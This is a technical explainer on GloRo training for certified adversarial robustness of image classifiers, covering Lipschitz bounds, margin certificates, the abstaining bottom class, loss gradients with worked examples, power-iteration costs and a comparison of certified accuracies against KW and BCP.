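# GloRo losses for certified robustness and the cost of extending them

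## Certified robustness, margins and Lipschitz bounds

A classifier has certified robustness when its predictions come with a mathematical proof that no change to the input within a stated distance alters the predicted class. GloRo, short for "globally robust", is a method for training neural networks that have this property. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) introduced it for image classifiers. Its training loss includes a bound on how fast the network's outputs can change as its input changes. Later researchers revised the loss or added computation to each training step in the hope of proving more predictions stable. All of these methods use the same mathematical relation between the scores a network gives to its classes and the distance an input can move without changing the predicted class.

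### Adversarial examples and certificates

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output a different class they had chosen. They found one for every image and every network they tried. With the image classifier AlexNet, the altered images looked the same as the originals to a person, but the network labelled every one shown in the paper an ostrich. They named such inputs adversarial examples. Random noise is far less harmful. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the images hardly readable still left about half correctly classified, while a much weaker adversarial change left none.

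Stability against the worst case is called local robustness. If F(x) is the class that a network assigns to the input x, the network is locally robust at x with radius ε when F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ at distance at most ε from x. Distance is measured in the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. The usual radius for small colour images is 36/255, or about 0.14 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that size could shift one colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or a hundred values by 3.6 steps each.

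No useful classifier is locally robust everywhere, because some inputs lie right beside a boundary between two classes, so the practical task is to find out at which inputs it is robust. A certificate is a radius, computed from the network and the input, within which local robustness provably holds. GloRo networks have an extra output for inputs near a boundary, the bottom class ⊥, which wins when the network cannot certify its prediction. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that robustness and certifiability are independent. A network may be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it, and a simple linear classifier can always be certified, though the radius may be tiny.

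A certificate also doesn't show that the prediction is right. If a network labels a cat as a dog, a certificate at that image means only that the network labels every nearby image as a dog too. The standard measure, certified accuracy, therefore counts a test input only if the network classifies it correctly and the certificate reaches the stated radius. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly, 65 of its predictions are certified at radius ε, and 60 images meet both conditions. Its clean accuracy is 80% and its certified accuracy is 60%. The 20 images that are correct but uncertified may or may not be robust, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. Accuracy under an actual attack is an upper bound, since the attack may miss some adversarial examples. Papers abbreviate certified accuracy as VRA (verified robust accuracy) or CRA (certified robust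 accuracy).

### Lipschitz bounds

A ball of radius ε contains infinitely many inputs, so no one can test them all. The way round this is a limit on how fast the network's outputs can change. A function f satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L if, for all x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The smallest L that satisfies the condition is the function's Lipschitz constant, and any number proved to be at least that large is a Lipschitz bound. The condition applies to the logits, the network's raw scores for the classes, because the predicted class jumps at a decision boundary and no finite L satisfies the condition across a jump.

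Lipschitz bounds multiply when one function feeds another. If h has bound B, it maps two inputs at distance d to outputs at most B·d apart. If g has bound A and takes those outputs as its inputs, its own outputs are at most A·B·d apart. A deep network is a chain of such functions, so the product of its layers' bounds is a bound for the whole network.

For a linear layer, x ↦ Wx + b, the bias b cancels when one output is subtracted from the other, leaving W(x − x′). The most W can stretch a vector is its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. Some vector is stretched by exactly that factor, so no smaller bound is valid. Convolutions are also linear, and programs usually estimate their spectral norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The common activation ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never moves two values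 further apart and has Lipschitz constant 1.

Szegedy and colleagues made this calculation for AlexNet. The bounds of its eight layers were between 2.75 and 11, and their product is about 793,000. They cautioned that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small enough bound rules them out.

The product can also be much larger than the true constant, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes this looseness as a source of extremely small certified radii. Some researchers therefore build networks from orthogonal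 layers, which preserve length and so keep the product close to the true constant.

### The margin certificate

Let A be the class that the network predicts at x, and let B be any rival. The margin m(x) is the logit of A minus the logit of B. Suppose that K is a Lipschitz bound for this margin. For any x′ within ε of x, the margin can fall by at most Kε, so

m(x′) ≥ m(x) − Kε.

If m(x) > Kε, the right-hand side is positive, so the logit of A stays above the logit of B at every x′ in the ball. If the same condition holds for every rival, each with its own K, no perturbation within ε changes the class. An input that fails this condition may still be robust. The certified radius is the smallest value of m(x)/K over the rivals. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, states the theorem for general ℓp norms.

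A linear model with two classes and two input values shows the rule at work. Let the logits be

f₁(x) = 3x₁ + 5x₂ and f₂(x) = x₂ + 2.

At x = (1, 1) the logits are 8 and 3, so the model predicts class 1 with a margin of 5. The margin at any input is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, and its Lipschitz constant is the length of the vector (3, 4), which is 5. The certified radius is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, 5/5 = 1. At ε = 0.5 the margin can fall by at most 2.5, so the prediction cannot change. The radius of 1 is also the exact distance to the boundary, since moving that distance straight towards it leads to (0.4, 0.2), where both logits equal 2.2. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the general formula for a two-class linear model, |w·x + b|/‖w‖, which also gives 1 here.

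Cruder choices of K keep the proof valid but shrink the radius. Leino and colleagues' simplest version adds the bounds of the two logits, which assumes that one falls as fast as possible while the other rises as fast as it can. In the example, this gives K ≈ 6.83 and a radius of 0.73. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove a version that needs only one bound L for the whole output vector, with K = √2·L. The factor is √2 because moving the output vector a distance d changes the difference between two of its entries by at most √2·d. In the example, L is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, about 5.89, and the radius drops to 0.60. Both papers also give tighter versions that bound the margin directly.

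### Why ordinary networks get useless certificates

Leino and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They computed that its global bound K, which is valid over the whole input space, was roughly 10 million, so a certificate at 36/255 would need a margin of about 1.4 million. The network classified 85.7% of the test images correctly, but its certified accuracy was 0%.

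The loose bound explains only part of this failure. Under a standard attack, the same network's accuracy fell to 31.9%, so more than half of the test images had an adversarial example within that radius and could not be validly certified at it. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of another ordinary network, a ResNet-56, around a single CIFAR-10 image. The margin was 10.2 at the image itself and fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so even a perfect bound could not have certified half the usual radius. For the same image, a network with a controlled Lipschitz constant had a certified radius of about 0.24.

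Ordinary training can lower the loss by making the network's function steeper, without making it more stable. Multiplying the last layer by ten makes every margin ten times larger, but it does the same to the Lipschitz bound, so the certified radius does not change. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, still falls on correctly classified inputs because their margins have grown. Penalising the bound alone does not solve the problem, because a constant function has the smallest possible bound but no margins. The loss has to reward large margins and a small bound together.

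Tsuzuku and colleagues trained networks against a Lipschitz bound before GloRo existed. During training they added √2·L·c to every logit except the correct one, where L is the bound and c is the radius they wanted, so that the correct class had to lead by more than the bound allows a perturbation of size c to remove. On a small convolutional network, the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than the median perturbation an attack needed to fool the ordinary network (0.97). Training also made the bound more accurate. The computed bound was about 40 times the steepest slope found by search for the ordinary network, but only 1.42 times after margin training. A bound that is too loose to be useful on an existing network can therefore become useful on a network trained against it, and GloRo depends on this. The radius c must still be chosen carefully, because for an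 extremely large c the best solution is again a constant function.

### Other ways to defend a classifier

Adversarial training puts adversarial examples into the training set. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used an early form of it, with a fast method for generating the examples. In the common form today, each training step searches around every input for the perturbation that raises the loss most, then updates the weights on the perturbed inputs. This search is approximate and may miss the worst case, so it doesn't prove that the model is robust. According to Cohen and colleagues, one can say at most that a specific attack found no adversarial example. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound.

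Exact verification encodes the network and all permitted perturbations as a system of constraints and passes this system to a solver, which either proves that the class cannot change or produces a counterexample. For ReLU networks this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. Relaxed verifiers are faster but, like the margin certificate, sometimes fail to certify a robust input.

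Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise of strength σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy with the network and returns the most frequent class. If the top class has probability p under the noise and the runner-up has probability q, the result is stable within a distance of (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)) from the input, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee is probabilistic because p and q are estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per input, accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate and needed 110 seconds for each image from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that 50,000 images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours at that rate. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) reduces one ImageNet set-up from 2,000 forward runs per input to 51, but loses some certificates and guarantees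 robustness only on average over inputs, not for each one. Smoothing works with any network, however, and tends to perform better than Lipschitz networks when computing time is plentiful. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) places the two at opposite ends of a trade-off, since Lipschitz networks need little computing time but are less accurate.

### Counting the cost of training

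Lipschitz methods save time at certification but require more computation in training. This computation can be measured in gradient passes, each consisting of one forward run and one backward run of the network on a batch of inputs. The forward run computes the loss, and the backward run computes how each weight affects it. An ordinary training step uses one pass and then updates the weights. Adversarial training with a ten-step search needs about eleven passes per update, ten for the search and one for learning.

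Extra work other than a full gradient pass can take little or much computation, depending on whether the whole batch shares it. A global Lipschitz bound depends only on the weights, so one calculation per step serves every input. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that this takes about as much computation as adding one input to the batch, which is an increase of less than 1% for a batch of 128. The batch also shares operations on the weight matrices, such as keeping them orthogonal. A local bound, valid only near one input, is usually smaller and could certify more, but it requires a separate calculation for each input. Leino and colleagues note that its memory use therefore grows with the batch, which reduces the number of inputs that can be processed in parallel.

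The difference persists after training. The weights are then fixed, and so is the global bound, so certifying a new input takes one forward pass and a margin comparison, while a local bound requires a new calculation for each input.

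## How the GloRo loss works

The margin certificate compares a network's margin with the product Kε. This comparison can be made after training, but a network trained in the ordinary way fails it on almost every input. Leino and colleagues built the comparison into the network as an extra output, the bottom class ⊥. Training the enlarged network as an ordinary classifier then improves accuracy and certification together.

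### Global robustness

Local robustness describes a network at a single input, and it fails near every decision boundary. Leino and colleagues wanted a property that a whole network could have, so they let the network abstain near boundaries by answering ⊥. If F(x) is the network's answer, which may be ⊥, the network is globally robust with radius ε when every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂ satisfies

‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε ⟹ F(x₁) = F(x₂), or F(x₁) = ⊥, or F(x₂) = ⊥.

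Two inputs within ε of each other therefore never receive different ordinary classes. A path from a picture of a cat to a picture of a dog must cross a region of ⊥ at least ε wide. A network that outputs ⊥ everywhere also satisfies the definition, so global robustness is useful only if the network is also accurate. Ideally, the ⊥ regions would lie where no real images occur.

Abstaining means only that the certificate failed, so a user who prefers an uncertified answer to none can ignore ⊥ and take the class with the highest ordinary logit. Clean accuracy uses only the ordinary logits. Certified accuracy is the plain accuracy of the enlarged network, because ⊥ always counts as a mistake.

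### The ⊥ logit

Let f₁, …, f_C be the logits for C classes, and let j be the class with the highest logit at x. For each rival i, let K_ji be a Lipschitz bound for the margin f_j − f_i. The extra output is

f_⊥(x) = max over i ≠ j of [f_i(x) + εK_ji].

A perturbation of size ε can reduce the predicted class j's margin over another class i by at most εK_ji. The formula adds this amount to the logit of each other class i and takes the maximum. If f_j is higher than this maximum, class j has the highest logit throughout the ball. Otherwise, including in a tie, the network outputs ⊥. The ordinary logits don't change.

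In the simplest version, K_ji is the sum of the separate bounds for the two logits. A tighter bound follows from the structure of the last layer. Most classifiers end in a linear layer, f_i(x) = w_i·h(x) + b_i, where h(x) is the output of all the layers below and w_i is the weight vector of class i. The margin is then

f_j(x) − f_i(x) = (w_j − w_i)·h(x) + b_j − b_i.

When the input moves from x to x′, the biases cancel and the margin changes by (w_j − w_i)·(h(x) − h(x′)). A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, and h moves by at most L_h·‖x − x′‖ if L_h is a Lipschitz bound for the layers below. This gives

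K_ji = ‖w_j − w_i‖ · L_h.

Tsuzuku and colleagues had already stated a certificate with this bound. It is tighter than the simple version, which adds the lengths of the two weight vectors, because classes often respond to the same features. Suppose w_j = (3, 1) and w_i = (3, −1). A change in the first feature shifts both logits equally, so the margin stays the same. The difference of the vectors is (0, 2), with length 2, while their separate lengths add up to about 6.3, so the simple version would make K more than three times as large as necessary.

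The factor L_h is the same for every pair of classes, so a ten-class network needs one bound for the lower layers and 45 differences between weight vectors.

Because K_ji varies from pair to pair, the rival that determines the ⊥ logit may not be the runner-up. With ε = 0.5, a rival with logit 2.4 and bound 2 reaches 3.4, but a rival with logit 1.8 and bound 4 reaches 3.8. Brau and colleagues describe a version that uses a single bound L for the whole output vector, so the ⊥ logit is always the runner-up's logit plus √2·L·ε. For a network with L = 1 and the usual radius of 36/255, the certificate therefore holds whenever the winning class's logit exceeds the runner-up's by more than about 0.20.

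### Why an answer other than ⊥ is a certificate

Leino and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if the enlarged network outputs anything other than ⊥ at x, that output is the original network's prediction, and the original network is locally robust at x with radius ε. The proof takes three steps.

1. Every rival's logit is at most f_⊥(x), because f_⊥(x) is the highest of the rivals' logits after a non-negative addition to each. Only the predicted class j can beat ⊥. If the answer is not ⊥, it must be j, and f_j(x) > f_⊥(x).
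2. Since f_⊥(x) is at least f_i(x) + εK_ji for every rival i, the margin f_j(x) − f_i(x) is greater than εK_ji for every rival.
3. This is the condition of the margin certificate, so class j keeps the highest logit at every x′ within ε of x.

The enlarged network therefore outputs ⊥ at every input within ε of a decision boundary. It may also output ⊥ further away, because a loose K makes the ⊥ regions wider than necessary. The proof holds however the network was trained, provided that K_ji is a true upper bound throughout the ball around x, so either a local or a global bound would work. Leino and colleagues use a global bound and prove in a separate theorem that this need not reduce the number of points a network can certify.

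### Why half the radius is enough for global robustness

Theorem 2 states that an enlarged network built with radius ε/2 is globally robust with radius ε. To see why, suppose that x₁ and x₂ are at most ε apart and that the enlarged network outputs c₁ at x₁ and c₂ at x₂, neither of them ⊥. Their midpoint is at most ε/2 from each, so it lies in the certified balls around both. By Theorem 1, the original network must then predict both c₁ and c₂ at the midpoint. It predicts only one class at a point, so c₁ = c₂.

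A network with one input value shows where the factor of two comes from. Let f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = −x, so that the boundary is at zero, the margin is 2|x| and K is 2. If the network is built with radius ε/2, it outputs ⊥ for inputs from −ε/2 to ε/2. This region extends ε/2 on each side of the boundary, so the two classes are more than ε apart. Leino and colleagues state the same idea in their conference slides by requiring that, at every input, the network either is locally robust with radius ε/2 or outputs ⊥.

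The experiments used networks built with the full radius ε, because certified accuracy counts local robustness at ε. Such a network is globally robust with radius 2ε. At the usual ε of 36/255, any two inputs that receive different ordinary classes are more than 72/255 (about 0.28) apart.

### Training with ordinary cross-entropy

Each training image has a label, usually stored as a row of zeros with a single 1 at the correct class. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's software library, *gloro*, adds one more zero to each row for an extra class, ⊥. Because ⊥ is never the correct answer, a standard classification loss penalises the network whenever it gives weight to ⊥.

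The standard loss is cross-entropy. It first turns the logits, now including f_⊥, into probabilities:

p_k = e^{f_k} / (e^{f₁} + … + e^{f_C} + e^{f_⊥}).

The loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. When the network classifies the input correctly, so that j = y, the loss can also be written in terms of margins:

loss = log(1 + Σ e^{−(f_y − f_i)} + e^{−(f_y − f_⊥)}),

where the sum runs over the rivals i. Without the last term this would be the ordinary cross-entropy. The last term is at least 1 when the certificate fails and less than 1 when it holds. An input that is correct but uncertified therefore always has a loss above log 2, or about 0.69. For a misclassified input the loss is at least log 3, about 1.10, because the predicted class and ⊥ both score at least as high as the correct class. A loss below 0.69 thus proves that the network classifies the training input correctly and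 certifies it, provided that K is a true bound. The reverse does not hold, since a certified input can have a higher loss.

Training follows the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each quantity. Let r be the rival that sets the ⊥ logit of a correctly classified input. The derivatives are

- for the correct class's logit: −(1 − p_y);
- for the logit of rival r: p_r + p_⊥;
- for the logit of any other rival i: p_i;
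- for the bound K_yr: ε·p_⊥.

Gradient descent moves each quantity against its derivative, so it raises the correct logit and lowers the others, which enlarges the margins. The logit of rival r gets an extra downward push of p_⊥ because it appears twice in the loss, once as itself and once inside f_⊥. The derivative for K_yr, a term absent from ordinary cross-entropy, is positive, so the update also lowers the Lipschitz bound. Both effects of ⊥ shrink as p_⊥ approaches zero, which happens once the network certifies the input comfortably.

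The loss pushes K_yr down through all the weights that determine it. K_yr is the product of ‖w_y − w_r‖ and the spectral norms of the layers below, so reducing any one of these factors by 1% reduces K_yr by 1%. To lower K_yr, the update moves the two class vectors closer together and shrinks each lower layer along the direction it stretches most. But increasing the margin may require moving the class vectors apart. Training can achieve both goals only by producing a larger margin for the same K_yr. For example, it can align h(x) more closely with w_y − w_r, or shrink a layer along directions that it stretches strongly but that don't help separate the classes.

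The GloRo loss also removes the false gain from scaling up the last layer. Multiplying that layer by ten multiplies the difference f_y − f_⊥ by ten. On an uncertified input this difference is negative, so the ⊥ term grows and the loss can rise. Scaling is guaranteed to lower the loss only on inputs that are already certified.

The network also cannot reduce its loss by abstaining, because when p_⊥ is close to 1, p_y is close to zero and the loss is large. A network with ten equal, constant logits has K = 0 and an f_⊥ equal to the other logits, which gives a loss of log 11, or about 2.40, on every input. For a moderate ε, training can reach a much lower loss. Only an extremely large ε can push the network towards a constant function, as in Tsuzuku and colleagues' method.

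### A worked example

Suppose a three-class network gives the correct class a logit of 3.0 and its rivals 2.4 and 1.8. The margin bound is 2 for both rivals, and ε is 0.5.

Adding 0.5 × 2 = 1 to each rival logit gives 3.4 and 2.8, so the ⊥ logit is 3.4. This is higher than the predicted class's 3.0, so the network outputs ⊥ even though its ordinary prediction is correct. The certified radius is 0.6/2 = 0.3 against the first rival and 1.2/2 = 0.6 against the second, so only the first prevents certification at 0.5.

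The GloRo cross-entropy is

log(1 + e^{−0.6} + e^{−1.2} + e^{0.4}) = log(1 + 0.549 + 0.301 + 1.492) ≈ 1.21.

Ordinary cross-entropy, which omits the ⊥ term, would be 0.62. With that term included, the probabilities are 0.30 for the correct class, 0.16 and 0.09 for the rivals, and 0.45 for ⊥. The derivative of the GloRo loss is −0.70 for the correct logit, 0.61 for the first rival, 0.09 for the second and 0.22 for the first rival's bound. Most of the downward pressure falls on the first rival, which blocks the certificate. The second rival receives less than under ordinary cross-entropy, where its derivative would be 0.16. The later EMMA loss is designed to address this weaker pressure on the other rivals.

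The certificate holds once the first margin exceeds half its bound. If the bound stays at 2, the correct logit has to rise above 3.4 or the first rival's logit has to fall below 2.0. If the logits stay the same, the first rival's bound has to fall below 1.2. The second rival's bound needs no change, because it could be as high as 2.4. The table shows the effect of several changes, using the same bound K for both rivals.

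| Change | Logits | K | ⊥ logit | Certified radius | GloRo loss | Ordinary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0, 2.4, 1.8 | 2 | 3.4 | 0.30 | 1.21 | 0.62 |
| Raise the correct logit | 3.5, 2.4, 1.8 | 2 | 3.4 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Halve the bound | 3.0, 2.4, 1.8 | 1 | 2.9 | 0.60 | 1.01 | 0.62 |
| Smaller changes to both | 3.1, 2.3, 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.05 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Multiply the last layer by ten | 30, 24, 18 | 20 | 34 | 0.30 | 4.02 | 0.002 |

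Ordinary cross-entropy does not track the certified radius. It stays the same when halving the bound doubles the radius, and it falls almost to zero when the last layer is multiplied by ten, which leaves the radius at 0.30. The GloRo loss responds correctly to both changes.

If the outputs are the same but the correct class is the one with logit 2.4, the network misclassifies the input and the GloRo loss is 1.81. The ⊥ logit is still 3.4, but it is now computed from the correct class's logit. Raising that logit by 0.1 also raises the ⊥ logit by 0.1, so the gap between them does not narrow. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct logit is −0.39, compared with −0.70 under ordinary cross-entropy, so the update still raises that logit, but less strongly.

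### GloRo-TRADES

Plain cross-entropy fixes the balance between accuracy and robustness. Leino and colleagues certified more inputs with a loss that weights the two separately. They adapted this loss from TRADES, a form of adversarial training.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the observation that robust error has two parts. Some inputs are wrong without any perturbation. Others are correct but lie within ε of a decision boundary, so that a perturbation can make them wrong. TRADES has one term for each part:

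loss = L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′)).

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second measures how much the output can change when the input changes, and it doesn't use the label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes this term with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A search approximates x′ by starting at a small random distance from x, because the gradient at x is zero, and taking several steps to increase the divergence.

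GloRo-TRADES replaces the search with the ⊥ output:

loss = L_CE(f(x), y) + λ · D_KL(f̄(x) ‖ f(x)),

where L_CE is ordinary cross-entropy, f is the original network and f̄ is the network with ⊥ added. The greater the weight on ⊥, the greater the difference between their outputs.

One detail of the formula needs care, because f has no ⊥ output. If ⊥ has probability zero under f, the usual definition D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q) gives an infinite value for the order printed here. A program has to assign ⊥ a small positive probability under f or reverse the order. Zhang and colleagues note that the two outputs may change places in their own second term. In the reversed order, the divergence simplifies to −log(1 − p_⊥), and the whole loss becomes

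L_CE(f(x), y) − λ · log(1 − p_⊥).

At λ = 1 this equals the GloRo cross-entropy. In the worked example, the ordinary loss is 0.615 and the ⊥ term is 0.591, which add up to the 1.21 found above. At λ = 2 the loss would be about 1.80. The derivative with respect to K_yr becomes λ·ε·p_⊥, so the gradient that pushes the Lipschitz bound down grows in proportion to λ.

A large λ can do harm early in training, when many predictions are still wrong. The ⊥ term ignores the label and treats the predicted class as correct, so it rewards the network for making a wrong prediction more stable. In the misclassified version of the example, this effect outweighs the ordinary loss once λ exceeds about 2.2, and the update then lowers the correct class's logit.

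Leino and colleagues advise users of their library to start with a small λ and raise it, so that the network learns to be accurate as well as robust. For one network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they raised λ linearly from 0.1 to 2 over 500 passes through the training data. For Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, they raised it from 1.2 to 10 over 800 passes. For CIFAR-10 they kept it at 1.2 throughout. The radius in the loss need not equal the radius used for testing. On MNIST they trained one network at 1.74 and certified it at 1.58, which left some room for test inputs to have smaller margins than training inputs.

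A larger λ puts more weight on robustness in GloRo-TRADES but less in TRADES, where the weight is 1/λ. Both losses trade clean accuracy for robustness as the weight on robustness grows. When Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 in TRADES on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%, while accuracy under attacks that could change each colour value by up to 0.031 rose from 26.5% to 50.6%.

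More importantly, the two methods can err in opposite directions. TRADES may miss adversarial examples in its search, so its estimate of the robust error can be too low. The GloRo network counts an input as safe only if the bound proves it, so its estimate can be too high, and the loss penalises some inputs that are robust. A low GloRo loss on the training set is therefore evidence of a guarantee, as long as K is a true upper bound. A close estimate of K is enough during training, because the final certificates use a bound computed afterwards.

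The search also slows training. Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. GloRo-TRADES needs only one gradient pass per update, plus the calculation of the bound.

### What GloRo changed in Lipschitz-margin training

Much of this method existed before GloRo. Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training, published three years earlier, already used gradient descent to lower a global bound while enlarging the margins. Leino and colleagues call it the closest work in spirit to their own. Their main change was to put the bound in a new logit instead of the existing ones.

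Lipschitz-margin training adds the bound to every logit except the correct one, so it needs the label. Certifying a new input, which has no label, requires a separate calculation. GloRo's ⊥ logit depends on the predicted class, so the network can compute it for any input. The same enlarged network therefore works for both training and certification, and it can be trained with any standard classification loss.

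The two losses also differ in how strongly they penalise each rival class. In the worked example, Lipschitz-margin training with the same pairwise bounds would change the logits to 3.0, 3.4 and 2.8. Its loss is 1.20, almost the same as GloRo's 1.21, but its derivative for the second rival is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for GloRo, even though the network can already certify the input against that rival at 0.5. Leino and colleagues consider it an advantage that GloRo avoids penalising classes whose boundaries are far from the input.

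The two losses differ more on misclassified inputs. When the correct class is the one with logit 2.4, Lipschitz-margin training raises both of the other logits by 1 and trains for the full certified margin at once. Its derivative for the correct logit is −0.87, compared with −0.39 for GloRo, so GloRo pushes less strongly toward correcting the input. GloRo's ⊥ term affects only the bound until the correct class has the highest logit.

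## What the original GloRo networks certified and what they cost

In 2021, Leino and colleagues tested GloRo on small image classifiers. Their networks certified more test images than networks trained with two leading certified training methods of the time, and each epoch (one pass through the training data) took far less time. Training is faster because GloRo calculates the global Lipschitz bound once per weight update and uses it for the whole batch.

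### Power iteration

To compute K, the program needs the spectral norm of every layer below the last. Power iteration estimates each norm separately. For a layer with weight matrix W, it starts from a random vector u of length 1 and repeats two steps:

1. Multiply u by W and rescale the result to length 1. Call this vector v.
2. Multiply v by the transpose Wᵀ and rescale the result to length 1. This is the new u.

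The estimate of the spectral norm is then vᵀWu. Any starting vector is a mixture of the layer's singular directions, and each round multiplies the part along each direction by the square of its singular value, so the direction that the layer stretches most soon dominates. If W doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, a vector u that starts with equal parts becomes proportional to (4, 1), then (16, 1), then (64, 1). The estimates are 1.84, 1.99 and 1.999, approaching the true norm of 2.

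Power iteration converges more slowly when the two largest singular values are close together. If they were 2 and 1.9, each round would shrink the unwanted part by only about 10%. The number of rounds needed also depends on the required precision, which may explain why published figures differ so much. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) treats 100 rounds as sufficient. In a test reported in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023), power iteration had not converged to numerical precision after 2,000 rounds, while an alternative that multiplies whole matrices needed fewer than 12.

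Convolutional layers need one change because their matrices are too large to write out. A layer that turns a 32 × 32 colour image into 32 channels of the same size has a matrix with about 100 million entries, even if its filters contain only 864 weights. Leino and colleagues used the solution from *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018), which is to run the convolution and the transposed convolution instead of multiplying by W and Wᵀ, respectively.

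Running many rounds for every layer at every update would still be slow. *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (2020) objects to power iteration because it makes training times prohibitive. But a program can store u between training steps. Each update changes the weights only slightly, so the stored u is already close to the new direction. With this shortcut, one round per step was enough in the experiments of *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). *PC Layer* (2026) applies the technique to the training of large language models. Leino and colleagues tried 1, 2, 5 and 10 rounds per step and used 5 for their main networks.

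An estimate from so few rounds can be too low but not too high, since a layer never maps a vector of length 1 to one longer than its spectral norm. A slightly low estimate does little harm during training, but a certificate based on it may be false. If the estimates for seven layers are each 1% too low, their product is about 7% too low, and the network will certify some inputs whose margins are too small for the proof to hold.

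Power iteration must therefore run to convergence before anyone relies on the certificates. Leino and colleagues did this after every epoch, with a tolerance of 0.00001, and computed all their certified accuracies from converged bounds. Their software library can then store the final constant in the model, which makes predictions faster but prevents further training. Convergence does not settle whether the computed number is a true upper bound on a real computer.

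### The cost of the bound in gradient passes

One round of power iteration sends a single vector forwards and backwards through each layer, which is about as much work as a gradient pass for one image. The main GloRo networks used five rounds. The table of training settings lists batches of 512 images, so the extra work is about 5/512, or 1%, of a gradient pass over the batch. The text beside the table gives a batch size of 256, which would make it 2%. The extra memory is also about what the network needs for one image.

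The program must also differentiate the bound with respect to the weights, but this adds little computation. If u and v are treated as constants, the derivative of vᵀWu with respect to W is the matrix vuᵀ. In experiments on Atari games, *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports no loss of performance from ignoring how the power iteration step depends on the weights. Even if the program differentiated through all five rounds, the total computation would probably stay at a few per cent of a gradient pass.

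Measured training times rose by much more. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ReLU network took 1.8 seconds per epoch and a GloRo ReLU network took 3.2 to 3.3 seconds, about 80% longer. One likely reason is that the rounds must run one after another on a single vector, which leaves most of a graphics processor idle. The number of operations is therefore a poor guide to running time for networks this small. The two measures should be closer in a larger network, where each multiplication uses more of the processor.

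### The 2021 comparison

Leino and colleagues used the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet datasets. They certified MNIST at radii of 0.3 and 1.58 and the other two at 36/255. The networks were small, with two to eight convolutional layers followed by two or three fully connected ones. They timed every method on a GeForce RTX 3080 except KW, a rival method that needed a Titan RTX for software reasons.

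The two main competing methods, KW and BCP, give deterministic guarantees, as GloRo does. Wong and Kolter's method, KW, replaces each ReLU with a convex region that contains all its possible input–output pairs. Finding the worst perturbation then becomes a convex optimisation problem. KW uses the problem's dual, which has the form of another network, to compute a valid bound without solving the problem exactly.

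BCP, by Lee, Lee and Park, uses local Lipschitz bounds. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) explains that BCP tracks two regions through the network for each image. A ball limits how far each layer's output as a whole can move, and a box gives each neuron its own lower and upper limits. The true outputs must lie inside both regions, so BCP searches for the worst logits within these limits and trains the network on them. GloRo leaves out the boxes, which saves a separate calculation for every image.

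The table shows certified accuracy in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets. For KW and BCP, Leino and colleagues took the accuracies from the original papers where they could.

| Method | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | MNIST, ε = 1.58 | CIFAR-10, ε = 36/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, ε = 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0 (99.2) | 0.0 (99.0) | 0.0 (85.7) | 0.0 (35.9) |
| GloRo | 95.7 (99.0) | 62.8 (97.0) | 58.4 (77.0) | 22.4 (35.5) |
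| KW | 94.0 (98.9) | 44.5 (88.1) | 50.9 (60.1) | out of memory |
| BCP | 84.7 (93.4) | 47.9 (92.4) | 51.3 (65.7) | 20.1 (28.8) |
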